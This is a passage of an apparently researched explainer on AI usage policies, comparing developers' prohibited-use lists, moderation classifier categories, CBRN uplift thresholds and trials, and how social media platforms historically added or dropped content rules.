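Sood (2026) reported in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that Claude enforces the cruelty rule mainly by ending the conversation. Anthropic introduced this ability for two models in August 2025 as part of exploratory work on model welfare, the question of whether an AI system has interests that matter morally. The rule does not mention banning users, but the policy's general terms let Anthropic suspend an account for any suspected violation. Goa points out that Anthropic has not published how often Claude ends conversations, so we cannot tell whether the rule affects dozens of people or thousands.

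The case for the rule is precautionary. One Claude model generated an estimate of 15–20% for the probability that it was conscious, and an Anthropic researcher had estimated 15% for an earlier model. A model's statements about itself are weak evidence, because they reflect human writing about consciousness and the model's training. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, rejects the idea that AI could be conscious. If he is right, the rule still restricts users little because it is so narrow.

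### Thirty developers in April 2024

OpenAI and Anthropic have unusually detailed policies. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) examined the binding rules of 30 developers as of April 18, 2024. Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. Nineteen of the developers were American, and twelve released their main model's weights, the files that let anyone run it.

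One researcher read each developer's policy line by line, listed every distinct use that any of them prohibited, and then checked which of these each policy named. The list had 127 uses. Anthropic named 69, the most of any developer, OpenAI and Cohere named 46 each, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates named six.

The table sets some of his counts beside the two companies' rules in November 2026.

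| Category | Policies that named it in April 2024 | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 26 of 30 | No general rule by that name | Bans |
| Harassment | 26 | Bans | Bans |
| Child harm or CSAM | 21 | Bans | Bans |
| Political campaigning or lobbying | 9 | Bans | Allows unless deceptive or disruptive |
| Weapons | 7 | Bans | Bans, in six points |
| Surveillance | 7 | Bans several kinds | Bans several kinds |
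| Eating disorders | 4 | Bans promotion | Bans promotion |

Four developers named eating disorders in April 2024, but OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them. Anthropic added disordered eating that June, and OpenAI's short list of October 2025 included it. Both companies were among the nine developers that restricted political content, but their written rules now differ. A campaign may draft a speech with Claude but not with ChatGPT.

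Only seven of the 30 developers named weapons, but the other 23 did not necessarily allow people to build bombs, because all 30 prohibited illegal uses. Klyman marked a category as present only if a policy used nearly the same words, so his counts show which categories developers named explicitly.

He suggests that some developers may respond more to political and reputational risk than to the severity of harm, because more of them named misinformation than child abuse. Another possible explanation is that a general ban on illegal content already covers child abuse images, which are illegal almost everywhere, whereas most false statements are legal, so a developer has to name them to prohibit them. Still, over 40 of the 127 uses were potentially illegal, so developers often named things that the general ban already covered.

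Some entries stem from local law or from the developer's products. The Chinese companies Baidu and DeepSeek prohibited content that subverts state power or damages national unity, in wording that drew on official Chinese guidance. Eleven Labs, whose main model generates speech, banned users from tricking people into revealing passwords, perhaps because scammers can clone voices. AI21 Labs banned automatically posting generated text where more than 100 people might see it, a rule similar to OpenAI's early one on tweet generators.

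Klyman also measured how similar the policies were:

agreement = (uses that both policies name + uses that neither names) ÷ 127

Short policies score highly on this measure because it counts every use that neither policy names as agreement. Together's policy named seven uses and the Technology Innovation Institute's named six. Even if the two had no entry in common, both would leave out the remaining 114 uses, and their agreement would be 90%.

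Low agreement is more informative when both developers have long policies. Anthropic's list was the longest, with 69 uses to Meta's 44, but agreement between the two was below 60%, so at least 13 of Meta's uses must have been missing from Anthropic's list. A cloud company that offers both developers' models has to apply different rules to each, and Klyman found little evidence that such companies had built the means to do so.

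Developers that release weights find it even harder to enforce their rules, because people can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see them. These developers named slightly more prohibited uses on average, 24.5 compared with 20. This may be partly because it is easier to add a rule when nobody expects the company to enforce it. Klyman also mentions that many of them reuse standard licences that already include a long list.

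### The lists that software uses

Software that checks prompts and replies usually works from a separate, shorter list. The lists from OpenAI, Meta and MLCommons have been especially influential. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation tool that scores text, and now images, for each category. Meta offers Llama Guard, a guard model that anyone can download. MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes a benchmark that grades chatbots on their replies to hazardous prompts.

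Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write posts saying that people can vote by text message. The table shows which category, if any, each list has for this kind of false voting information.

| List | Date | Categories | Category for false voting information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool, at launch | August 2022 | 7 | None |
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | 6 | None |
| MLCommons benchmark, version 0.5 | April 2024 | 13 | Elections, but with no test prompts |
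| Llama Guard 2 | April 2024 | 11 | None |
| Llama Guard 3 | July 2024 | 14 | Elections |
| OpenAI's moderation tool, revised | September 2024 | 13 | None |
| MLCommons benchmark, version 1.0 | December 2024 | 12 | Specialised advice |
| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | 14 | Elections |

Meta based Llama Guard 2 on the MLCommons list but left out elections and defamation. It explained that a model would need up-to-date facts to judge whether a statement in either category was true. Three months later it included both in Llama Guard 3, but defined the elections category as false information about electoral systems and processes, such as when and where to vote. The large platforms also kept their rules on this kind of false election information.

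MLCommons moved elections into its specialised advice category, alongside health, law and finance. That category fits cases where a voter asks for help and gets a wrong answer, but it fits less well when a user wants false information to deceive others.

None of these lists has a category for misinformation in general, although 26 of the 30 developers banned it. The lists also differ on harassment. OpenAI's tool has had a harassment category since 2023, which would cover the fifty insulting messages to a classmate, but Llama Guard 3 and the MLCommons benchmark have none. Their other categories might cover a message that threatens violence, as a crime, or one that attacks the classmate's religion, as hate, but messages that only mock his clothes don't clearly fit any category.

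All the lists include self-harm, but OpenAI's tool gives separate scores for promoting it, giving instructions for it, and stating an intent to hurt oneself. This resembles the platforms' distinction between promotion and disclosure, and it lets a developer block instructions but direct users to a helpline if they disclose a plan. Llama Guard has a single category for all of these cases, so a developer needs another way to tell them apart.

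Meta has moved weapons between categories in Llama Guard. The first version had a category for guns and illegal weapons. From the second version on, Meta gave weapons that can kill many people at once, such as chemical weapons, their own category and put illegal firearms under non-violent crimes. Someone comparing the two versions could mistakenly conclude that Meta had stopped checking for guns.

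A developer therefore can't enforce a usage policy just by turning on every category in one of these classifiers. Some rules also depend on facts outside the conversation. For example, when a company asks a model to rank job applicants, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review the ranking before anyone acts on it. The request may be worded the same whether or not there is such a person.

### Which categories came from social media?

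Most of AI developers' rules about what people write have clear precedents in platforms' rules, including those on hate, harassment, terrorism, self-harm, child abuse, non-consensual intimate imagery, spam and impersonation. OpenAI's rules for teenagers prohibit promoting "dangerous challenges", which platforms had to address after the Tide Pod craze. The first categories in OpenAI's moderation tool, such as hate, sexual content and graphic violence, would have been familiar to a Facebook moderator in 2010.

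AI developers' rules on hacking and malware resemble older rules in the terms that internet and cloud companies set for their customers. AI developers made these rules more prominent once their models could write and run code.

Many of the newer categories concern what a customer does with the model's output. A platform that only hosts posts would have little reason to write such rules. In 2023 Anthropic prohibited businesses from automating decisions about loans, jobs and housing. In 2024 it began to allow such uses if a professional reviewed the decisions and the business disclosed that it used AI. The 2026 policy lists eleven such areas and, for some decisions, requires review only when the outcome could hurt someone. For example, an insurer may let Claude approve a claim in full without human review, but not reduce the payment.

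Anthropic also added six kinds of physical action in 2026, such as steering a vehicle or adjusting a drug dose. If no person approves each action, someone must be able to watch the equipment and stop it, and safety limits on things like speed or temperature must not depend on the model.

Another group of rules closely follows European law. OpenAI bans using personal traits alone to predict whether someone will commit a crime, and inferring people's emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons. The EU's AI Act prohibits both. OpenAI updated its policy on January 29, 2025, to clarify "prohibitions under applicable laws", four days before that part of the Act began to apply.

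The remaining new rules protect the developer or its model. They cover jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), training rival models and reselling access. Anthropic's rules also cover cruelty toward its model. Platforms had rules against abusing their services too, but users can copy an AI model's abilities by asking it questions, which they could not do with Facebook.

### Does a shorter policy prohibit less?

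In 2025 OpenAI replaced details with general words, at least in its public policy, which was the opposite of what Facebook's early rule-writers had done. It could do this because it trains its models on the much longer Model Spec and its classifiers have their own definitions.

OpenAI's single line on "illicit activities, goods, or services" covers drug dealing, human trafficking and counterfeit handbags, which Anthropic lists separately. OpenAI can also apply this line to a new crime without editing it. Merging several rules into one therefore probably does not reduce what the policy prohibits when the conduct is clearly illegal.

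Dropping a category from a list can allow legal conduct that was previously banned. OpenAI's 2023 policy banned adult content, but its 2026 list has no general rule against pornography for adults. The 2026 list does prohibit sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content, the sexualisation of minors and exposing minors to sexual content. It is less clear whether misinformation is now allowed. OpenAI still bans deceit and election interference, so a user who knowingly spreads a false cure for money would break the rules. Someone who sincerely believes in the cure and asks for help promoting it may not, unless the request falls under the rule on tailored medical advice.

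Anthropic's policy, by contrast, grew longer and became more permissive about politics and violent fiction. Many of the additions are examples or exemptions that help users predict how the company will apply its rules. OpenAI's users get less of this help. For example, a novelist who wants to know whether "terrorism or violence" includes a fictional bombing has to check the Model Spec or try the request and see whether ChatGPT refuses.

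## Why did AI developers add a category for CBRN uplift?

CBRN uplift is the added ability an AI system gives someone to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, compared with other available sources. In April 2024, Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers and found that only seven named weapons. By then, however, Anthropic and OpenAI had each written a separate document about what they would do if their models could help people build weapons of mass destruction.

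Most categories that AI developers took from social media, such as harassment and nudity, describe content a moderator can see. Uplift is the difference between what someone can do with a chatbot's help and without it, so a moderator can't see it in a single reply. A chatbot that correctly explains how nerve agents affect the body gives no uplift to someone who could read the same thing in an encyclopedia. A long series of answers that are each public and harmless could give a lot if it saved a beginner months of mistakes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

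Developers based the CBRN category mainly on a forecast, whereas platforms often wrote rules after something had gone wrong. OpenAI says it published its framework "well before models approached" the capabilities in question. A footnote in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that new risks may call for safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

### The first frameworks

Early evidence came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful help from a model. In a 2023 classroom exercise, chatbots gave non-scientists information that could serve both research and weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) points out that the exercise had no control group, so nobody could tell how much the students would have found with a search engine.

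Anthropic released its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI followed that December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, under which it graded models from "low" to "critical" in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy.

Unlike usage policies, these frameworks are promises about what the developer itself will do. They depend on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards.

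The table gives the chemical and biological thresholds in OpenAI's April 2025 framework and in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | The model gives novices with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating known threats | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
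| Response | Strong safeguards against misuse before release, and tighter security | "ASL-3" protections, including classifiers, access controls and security against theft of the model |
| Higher threshold | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process without human intervention | The model can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need for a new weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse |
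| Response | Stops development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses, and advice to policymakers on detecting threats |

OpenAI measures the help its models give novices against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. That baseline stays fixed as search engines and rival chatbots improve. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet new laws, keeps the same two thresholds under the names Tier 2 and Tier 3.

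The current thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic don't cover radiological or nuclear weapons, despite the category's name. OpenAI moved both to a list of subjects for further research in 2025, explaining that much of the knowledge needed for a nuclear weapon is classified and that fissile material is hard to get. Those reasons apply less well to radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Anthropic still set thresholds for all four kinds of weapon in May 2025, but its 2026 policy names only chemical and biological ones. Its separate usage policy still bans all four.

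### Acting without proof in 2025

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to gentic.news, it was not sure that the model had crossed the threshold. In one Anthropic trial, Opus 4 had given people planning to acquire a biological weapon an uplift of 2.53 times, according to Gupta and colleagues' list of earlier studies. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic's trials contributed to the decision to apply the protections, and that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants.

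OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on the web. According to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the company has treated models as being over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it, even without direct evidence.

This reverses the usual burden of proof, because a company has to apply safeguards unless it has good evidence that a model isn't dangerous. The approach depends heavily on how well anyone can establish that a model falls below a threshold. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the experts described in its higher threshold. An outside review by MCNAIR pointed out that this conclusion relies heavily on tests that take a lot of human work.

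### Why did OpenAI stop tracking persuasion?

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. Under the original version, a model would reach the critical level for persuasion if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. A risk is "net new" if nobody could cause the harm in the same way without advanced AI. OpenAI considers harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

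OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of its problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would handle the rest through its rules against political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating influence operations. It did not say which criteria persuasion failed. Persuasion probably failed "net new", since the Internet Research Agency ran its fake American accounts without a chatbot. It would also be hard to measure how much one model's arguments contributed to an election result or a riot.

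In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the explanation unconvincing. He agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but argued that this does not excuse OpenAI from acting. The change matters because a capability on the tracked list can delay a release, whereas OpenAI can enforce a rule against political campaigning only once people are using the model.

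A related category, "harmful manipulation", returned in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with a California law and an EU code of practice. The category covers influence operations and election interference. The framework sets a much lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. But OpenAI has set levels only for biological weapons, not for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and still thinks monitoring after release is likely to work better than testing beforehand.

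### How an uplift trial works

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But it was unclear whether a novice could use such answers to do laboratory work, as one of the people who set out to test this wrote in a post for the evaluation group METR (2026).

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. The control group of 76 could use the internet. The treatment group of 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

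Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus not known to cause disease. The main outcome was whether a person completed the three core tasks, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from. The researchers compared the groups with a ratio:

risk ratio = share of the AI group that succeeded ÷ share of the internet group that succeeded

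Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, where a ratio of 2 would mean that people with AI succeeded twice as often.

If the control group also gets help from AI, a trial like this can understate any effect AI has. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, warns that search engines increasingly include AI answers and that participants can use chatbots at home. Active Site blocked AI tools in the laboratory, and only four people in the control group reported using them for study assistance.

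### What the main trials found

Other trials used written plans or computer-based problems, which cost less and avoid the dangers of a laboratory. RAND, an American research institute, had small teams plan a biological attack. Zhang and colleagues gave novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks. At Amazon, Gupta and colleagues asked people with a little relevant education to plan attacks with each of the four kinds of weapon, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones AI had helped with. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of whether Beam, a new model, gave more help in planning a biological weapon than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, did.

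| Trial | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | No significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64) |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 people | Risk ratio 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24–2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 people | Odds ratio 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63–6.87) |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 527 people | Material uplift only for radiological weapons |
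| Beam, 2026 | 20 people | Average score 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3; median 0 in both groups |

The 4.16 in Zhang and colleagues' trial is an odds ratio, not a risk ratio, so it compares the number of right answers for each wrong one. Accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. Novices with AI did better than experts on three of the four sets of questions that both groups answered. The models alone often did better still, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

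The contrast with Hong and colleagues' result suggests that AI helps novices more with computer-based problems than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) draws the same conclusion. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus when they used AI. The institute tested the written procedures in a laboratory.

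Gupta and colleagues' trial shows why the quality of a model's answers is a poor measure of uplift. Specialists judged that the model's instructions reached expert level in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the kind of weapon. Yet the model made a material difference only to the radiological plans. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a new plan with the model and when they revised an old one.

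Amazon then trained the model on examples aimed at the radiological problem and updated its content moderation. When Amazon repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the threshold. This trial found uplift only for radiological weapons, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's current thresholds leave out.

In the Beam trial, by contrast, the control group also used an AI model. The trial measured what releasing Beam would add to a world that already had Kimi K3. That comparison is reasonable for one developer, but if every developer compares its model only with the latest rival, each addition can look small while the total grows. Ten releases that each made an attacker 10% more capable would together make that attacker about 2.6 times as capable. OpenAI's framework avoids this problem by using a fixed baseline of 2021. However, it also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an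 equally capable model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI's remain stronger than the rival's.

### Why is "no effect found" weak evidence of safety?

Hong and colleagues' confidence interval for the ratio of success rates with and without AI runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Their main result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been above 1.

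The researchers had chosen the number of participants for a much easier set of tasks, expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. Because so few participants in either group succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference if AI doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

Other results from the trial point to a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. People with AI also got further through the steps of most tasks. Pooling all five tasks in a statistical model, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. The result still makes a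 very large effect unlikely, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025, but much stronger models have come out since.

The Beam trial is even weaker evidence. Each group had ten people, and the whole difference between the averages came from three who scored above zero, two with Kimi K3 and one with Beam. If one of those three had been assigned to the other group, the result could have been very different.

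Small trials are especially poor at detecting rare successes. If nobody in a group of 77 succeeds, the true success rate could still be almost 4%. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, argues that OpenAI's lower threshold is unclear about whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them to meet it. If 0.01% is enough, a trial would need about 10,000 people to produce even one success on average.

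One response is to run larger trials, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* recommends. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports on a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues instead that researchers should stop testing for statistical significance and describe in detail how AI changes what people do. Such descriptions would help a company find where its model is most useful to a beginner, but the company could not use them to judge whether the model had crossed a threshold unless it rewrote the threshold to fit them.

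### Should developers act before anyone is hurt?

A platform can usually wait until after the first bad case to add a restriction. Facebook restricted live video after the Christchurch attack, and the restriction could still prevent later broadcasts. But the first misuse involving a disease that spreads from person to person could be catastrophic. A developer also can't take back a model's weights after releasing them.

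Safeguards also take time to build. Anthropic published its plans for classifiers and tiered access in October 2024, seven months before it first applied ASL-3. If it had waited to start until a test showed that a model was dangerous, it would have had to delay the model or release it without the safeguards.

The main objection is that the threat models are speculative. OpenAI's criteria require a plausible path to severe harm, but an imaginative writer can describe many plausible paths. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* acknowledges that speculation and a lack of rigorous evidence have often driven the discussion. Forecasts have also been wrong. The experts and experienced forecasters surveyed about the Active Site trial expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed, far above the real results. The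 Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought human-caused outbreaks would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, but this is a guess because nobody has measured the link between the two.

Uplift trials make the argument less speculative, but they can't settle it, because no trial can carry out the plans it evaluates. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the specialists in their study could only estimate which plans would have worked.

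The critique of OpenAI's framework argues that biological, chemical and computer misuse is relatively low-stakes when people use a model through the company's servers, because small cases will probably come to light before large ones and the company can then withdraw the model. This argument works well for threats that grow gradually, such as most cyberattacks. It is weaker for a contagious disease, and it doesn't apply to models that anyone can download.

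The thresholds may also focus on the wrong people. Most trials test novices, but GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI agents can now run some specialised biological design tools by themselves, which makes the tools available to more people and lets experts try many more designs. The companies' higher thresholds cover experts, but trials with experts would need scarce specialists, and nobody knows how to measure someone's ability to make a weapon that doesn't yet exist.

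Critics also say this work draws attention away from harms that are already happening. Anthropic answers that its usage policy and other research cover those. But the frameworks give catastrophic risks a special status, because a company promises to hold back a model over them. Under OpenAI's criteria, a harm that reaches many people gradually, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, may not qualify for this status however common it becomes. OpenAI had planned for biological weapons since 2023, but it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests in October 2025, two months after the Raine family sued the company. The two kinds of work need different experts and compete only partly for the same money, so cutting one would not necessarily improve the other.

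### Access for verified biologists

Safeguards against biological weapons can obstruct ordinary science. A vaccine developer and someone planning an attack may both need to ask how a virus infects cells or evades the immune system. Anthropic's usage policy forbids modifying biological agents to change how easily they spread or how well they resist treatment. The company trains a classifier from written rules to separate permitted questions from forbidden ones, but the classifier can't determine why someone is asking. Anthropic tells users that a blocked reply does not by itself mean they have broken a rule.

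Anthropic's remedy is to vet researchers, who can apply for adjusted safeguards through the Life Sciences Verification Program. A similar programme exists for computer security researchers. Anthropic had outlined the idea in 2024, when it said it would judge applicants on how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their work was. OpenAI's framework also lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards that could justify releasing a powerful model.

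Verification lets a company loosen its settings for professional biologists while keeping them strict for everyone else. It works best for people whose employer can vouch for them, and less well for students, independent researchers and scientists in countries whose institutions the company doesn't know. It also relies on professionals being safe. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, and he would probably have passed a credential check. A company can reduce this risk by continuing to monitor verified users, but biologists with unpublished research may be reluctant to accept that.

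## What causes a category to be added or dropped?

Companies have added or dropped most categories after a newspaper story, a lawsuit, or action by an advertiser or a government. It is hard to say which mattered most, because several often come together and companies rarely explain their decisions fully. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, wrote their thresholds for biological weapons before anyone had made such a weapon with a chatbot's help.

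In the United States, platforms mostly did not have to write rules, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects them whether they remove a post or leave it up. In *The New Governors*, Klonick found three motives for moderating anyway: a belief in free speech (which limited how much they removed), a sense of corporate responsibility, and, most important in her view, the need to keep users on the site in order to sell advertising.

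These motives explain why a company has rules, but not why it changes one in a particular month. The table lists seven explanations for such changes and what we would expect to see if each were the main cause.

| Explanation | What one would expect |
|---|---|
| Public shock | A change follows an outcry within weeks or months and fits the incident closely |
| Law | Companies change their rules around the time a law passes, and the rules differ between countries |
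| Commercial pressure | Rules follow the wishes of advertisers, app stores or payment companies, even on lawful content |
| Political pressure | Rules change when power changes hands, without a new law |
| Litigation | The company facing the lawsuit changes first, on the subject of the lawsuit |
| Internal research | A change follows the company's own tests or investigations, sometimes before the public knows of the harm |
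| New technology | Several companies add similar rules soon after a tool appears |

### From outcry to exception

When Hurricane Sandy closed New York's subway in October 2012, Uber's software raised fares in response to the demand for cars, reportedly more than doubling them in many cases. Users and the press accused the company of price gouging, and on November 1 it stopped. In 2014 it agreed with the state's attorney general to cap its prices in emergencies.

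Ananny and Gillespie, in *Public Platforms*, use this case to describe a cycle. A disaster elsewhere or an event on the platform itself shocks the public into questioning how the platform normally works. If the outcry is strong enough, the company makes an exception. The ordinary rule survives, as Uber's surge pricing did, and the company can later have the exception "quietly undone". Their account implies that companies will add categories publicly after an outcry and may later drop them without an announcement.

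Klonick gives the press a smaller role, arguing that coverage changes a platform's rules mainly when users also organise or a public figure is involved. Facebook's removal of breastfeeding photos drew criticism from 2008, and the company changed its rules partly because women whose pictures it had removed campaigned on Facebook. Facebook had probably removed the photograph of the girl fleeing napalm thousands of times before 2016, but as far as Klonick knows, it had never restored it until the people affected included a well-known author, a newspaper editor and Norway's prime minister.

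Twitter's rule on targeted abuse is consistent with both public pressure and commercial interest as causes. In July 2013, Caroline Criado-Perez, who had campaigned for a woman to appear on British banknotes, received many rape threats on Twitter. So did Stella Creasy, a member of Parliament. Twitter had a button for reporting spam, but victims of abuse had to find a separate form and complete it for every incident. According to Motherboard's *The History of Twitter's Rules*, the company responded by adding a button for reporting abuse and 103 words on targeted abuse, which listed messaging someone from multiple accounts as one sign of it. Twitter also had a commercial reason to look safer, because it first sold shares to the public that November.

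A company that goes through enough of these episodes may start to prepare for the next one. *Modulating moderation* (De Keulenaar, Magalhães and Ganesh, 2023) traces Twitter's treatment of objectionable content from 2006 to 2022 and concludes that the company was building a "crisis-resistant speech architecture" that could adjust as public opinion changed. If this is right, later shocks should have produced fewer bans and more intermediate measures. Twitter's heavy use of warning labels from 2020 is consistent with that.

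Facebook, Twitter and YouTube became more likely to make substantive changes to their user policies as critical articles accumulated in British and American news outlets. Articles about a company's policies had no stronger effect than other bad press. The three platforms made 252 such changes between 2007 and early 2021, but that count includes changes to privacy policies and terms of service, and it doesn't separate additions from withdrawals.

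### Advertisers, app stores and payment companies

In early 2017 *The Times* of London reported that YouTube was showing well-known brands' advertisements with extremist videos. The British government, AT&T, Verizon and others suspended their advertising. In June YouTube added three kinds of video that could not carry advertisements: hateful content, incendiary and demeaning content, and videos that put children's characters in violent or sexual situations. These restrictions applied only to advertising, so people could still post such videos if they broke no other rule. *Empire and the megamachine* attributes the emphasis on "brand safety" in content rules to advertisers' aversion to risk.

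The advertising boycott of Facebook in July 2020 had a less certain effect. On June 26, as large companies were joining it, Mark Zuckerberg announced a ban on advertisements claiming that people of a particular race, religion or immigration status, among other groups, threatened others' safety or health. By October, Facebook had also introduced rules on stereotypes and Holocaust denial. Yet its advertising revenue from July to September was 22% higher than a year earlier. The lost sales were too small to matter much, so if the boycott influenced these rules, it was probably through publicity or the fear of a longer boycott.

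A single company that a platform can't replace can apply more pressure than a thousand advertisers. On November 16, 2018, Tumblr's app disappeared from Apple's App Store. Tumblr said an audit had found child sexual abuse images that were missing from the database it used to check uploads. Tumblr already banned such images, but on December 3 it announced a ban on nearly all adult content, including lawful photographs of sex and of what it called "female-presenting nipples".

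After failing to find one kind of image, Tumblr banned a much broader kind. The broader ban may have been easier to enforce, since software can recognise a naked body more reliably than it can judge someone's age. Tumblr had other motives too. Press reports said the ban had been in preparation for months and that Verizon, Tumblr's owner, wanted to sell more advertising. In November 2022, under a different owner, Tumblr allowed nudity again but not explicit sex. Its new chief executive, Matt Mullenweg, had explained that app stores and card companies made it impossible to return to the old rules.

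Payment companies acted even faster against Pornhub. On December 4, 2020, Nicholas Kristof of *The New York Times* described videos of child rape on the site. Pornhub stopped unverified users from uploading on December 8, while Visa and Mastercard were investigating. The two companies cut off payments on December 10, and on December 14 Pornhub took down the videos that unverified users had already posted, which were most of its library. In 2021, four years before the Take It Down Act, Mastercard set a standard of consent for much of the adult industry by announcing that sites taking its cards would have to verify the age and identity of everyone shown, keep evidence of their consent and review videos before publication.

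Payment companies can also push a site that depends on them into adopting a rule it doesn't want. In August 2021 OnlyFans, where many sex workers sell videos to subscribers, announced a ban on sexually explicit content and blamed its banks. It dropped the plan six days later, after an outcry from people who earned their living on the site, and said it had obtained the assurances it needed.

### The sex-trafficking law of 2018

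The US Congress narrowed Section 230 in 2018 with a law usually called FOSTA. It let victims and states bring certain sex-trafficking claims against websites, and made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution.

Companies changed their rules before the president signed FOSTA, the 2018 law against online sex trafficking. On March 21, the day the Senate passed the bill, Reddit banned the use of its site to arrange paid sexual services or to sell guns or drugs. Craigslist closed its personal ads within two days, saying that keeping them open would put its other services at risk. Most people who used those pages were not selling sex. By March 2021 federal prosecutors had brought only one case under the law's new criminal provision, so the law changed websites mainly through the fear of liability. Sex workers objected that they had lost the sites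 where they screened clients.

Platforms have often responded to a foreign country's laws by adding rules that apply only there. In 2006 Thailand threatened to block YouTube over twenty videos, some of which mocked its king by showing feet on his head. Nicole Wong, the company's lawyer, at first saw just "a stupid Photoshop", but after visiting Thailand she agreed to hide the videos there, except for criticism of the military. Turkey later demanded that YouTube remove insults to Atatürk, the country's founder, worldwide. YouTube refused, and Turkey blocked the site.

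Facebook, by contrast, removed content globally when it needed to comply with a country's demands, according to Klonick, who cites support for the PKK and Abdullah Öcalan as an example. Its moderators also had instructions to refer attacks on Atatürk and maps of Kurdistan to a supervisor. The ban that was applied to an American user's post about Öcalan in 2021 may therefore stem partly from Turkish law as well as from American lists of terrorist groups.

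A single lawsuit can also produce a rule. In 2009 the baseball manager Tony La Russa sued Twitter over an account that impersonated him. Twitter removed the account within a day of receiving the suit, though the account's profile described it as a parody. The next month Twitter introduced verified accounts, and it also added trademark infringement to its rules.

### Pressure without a law

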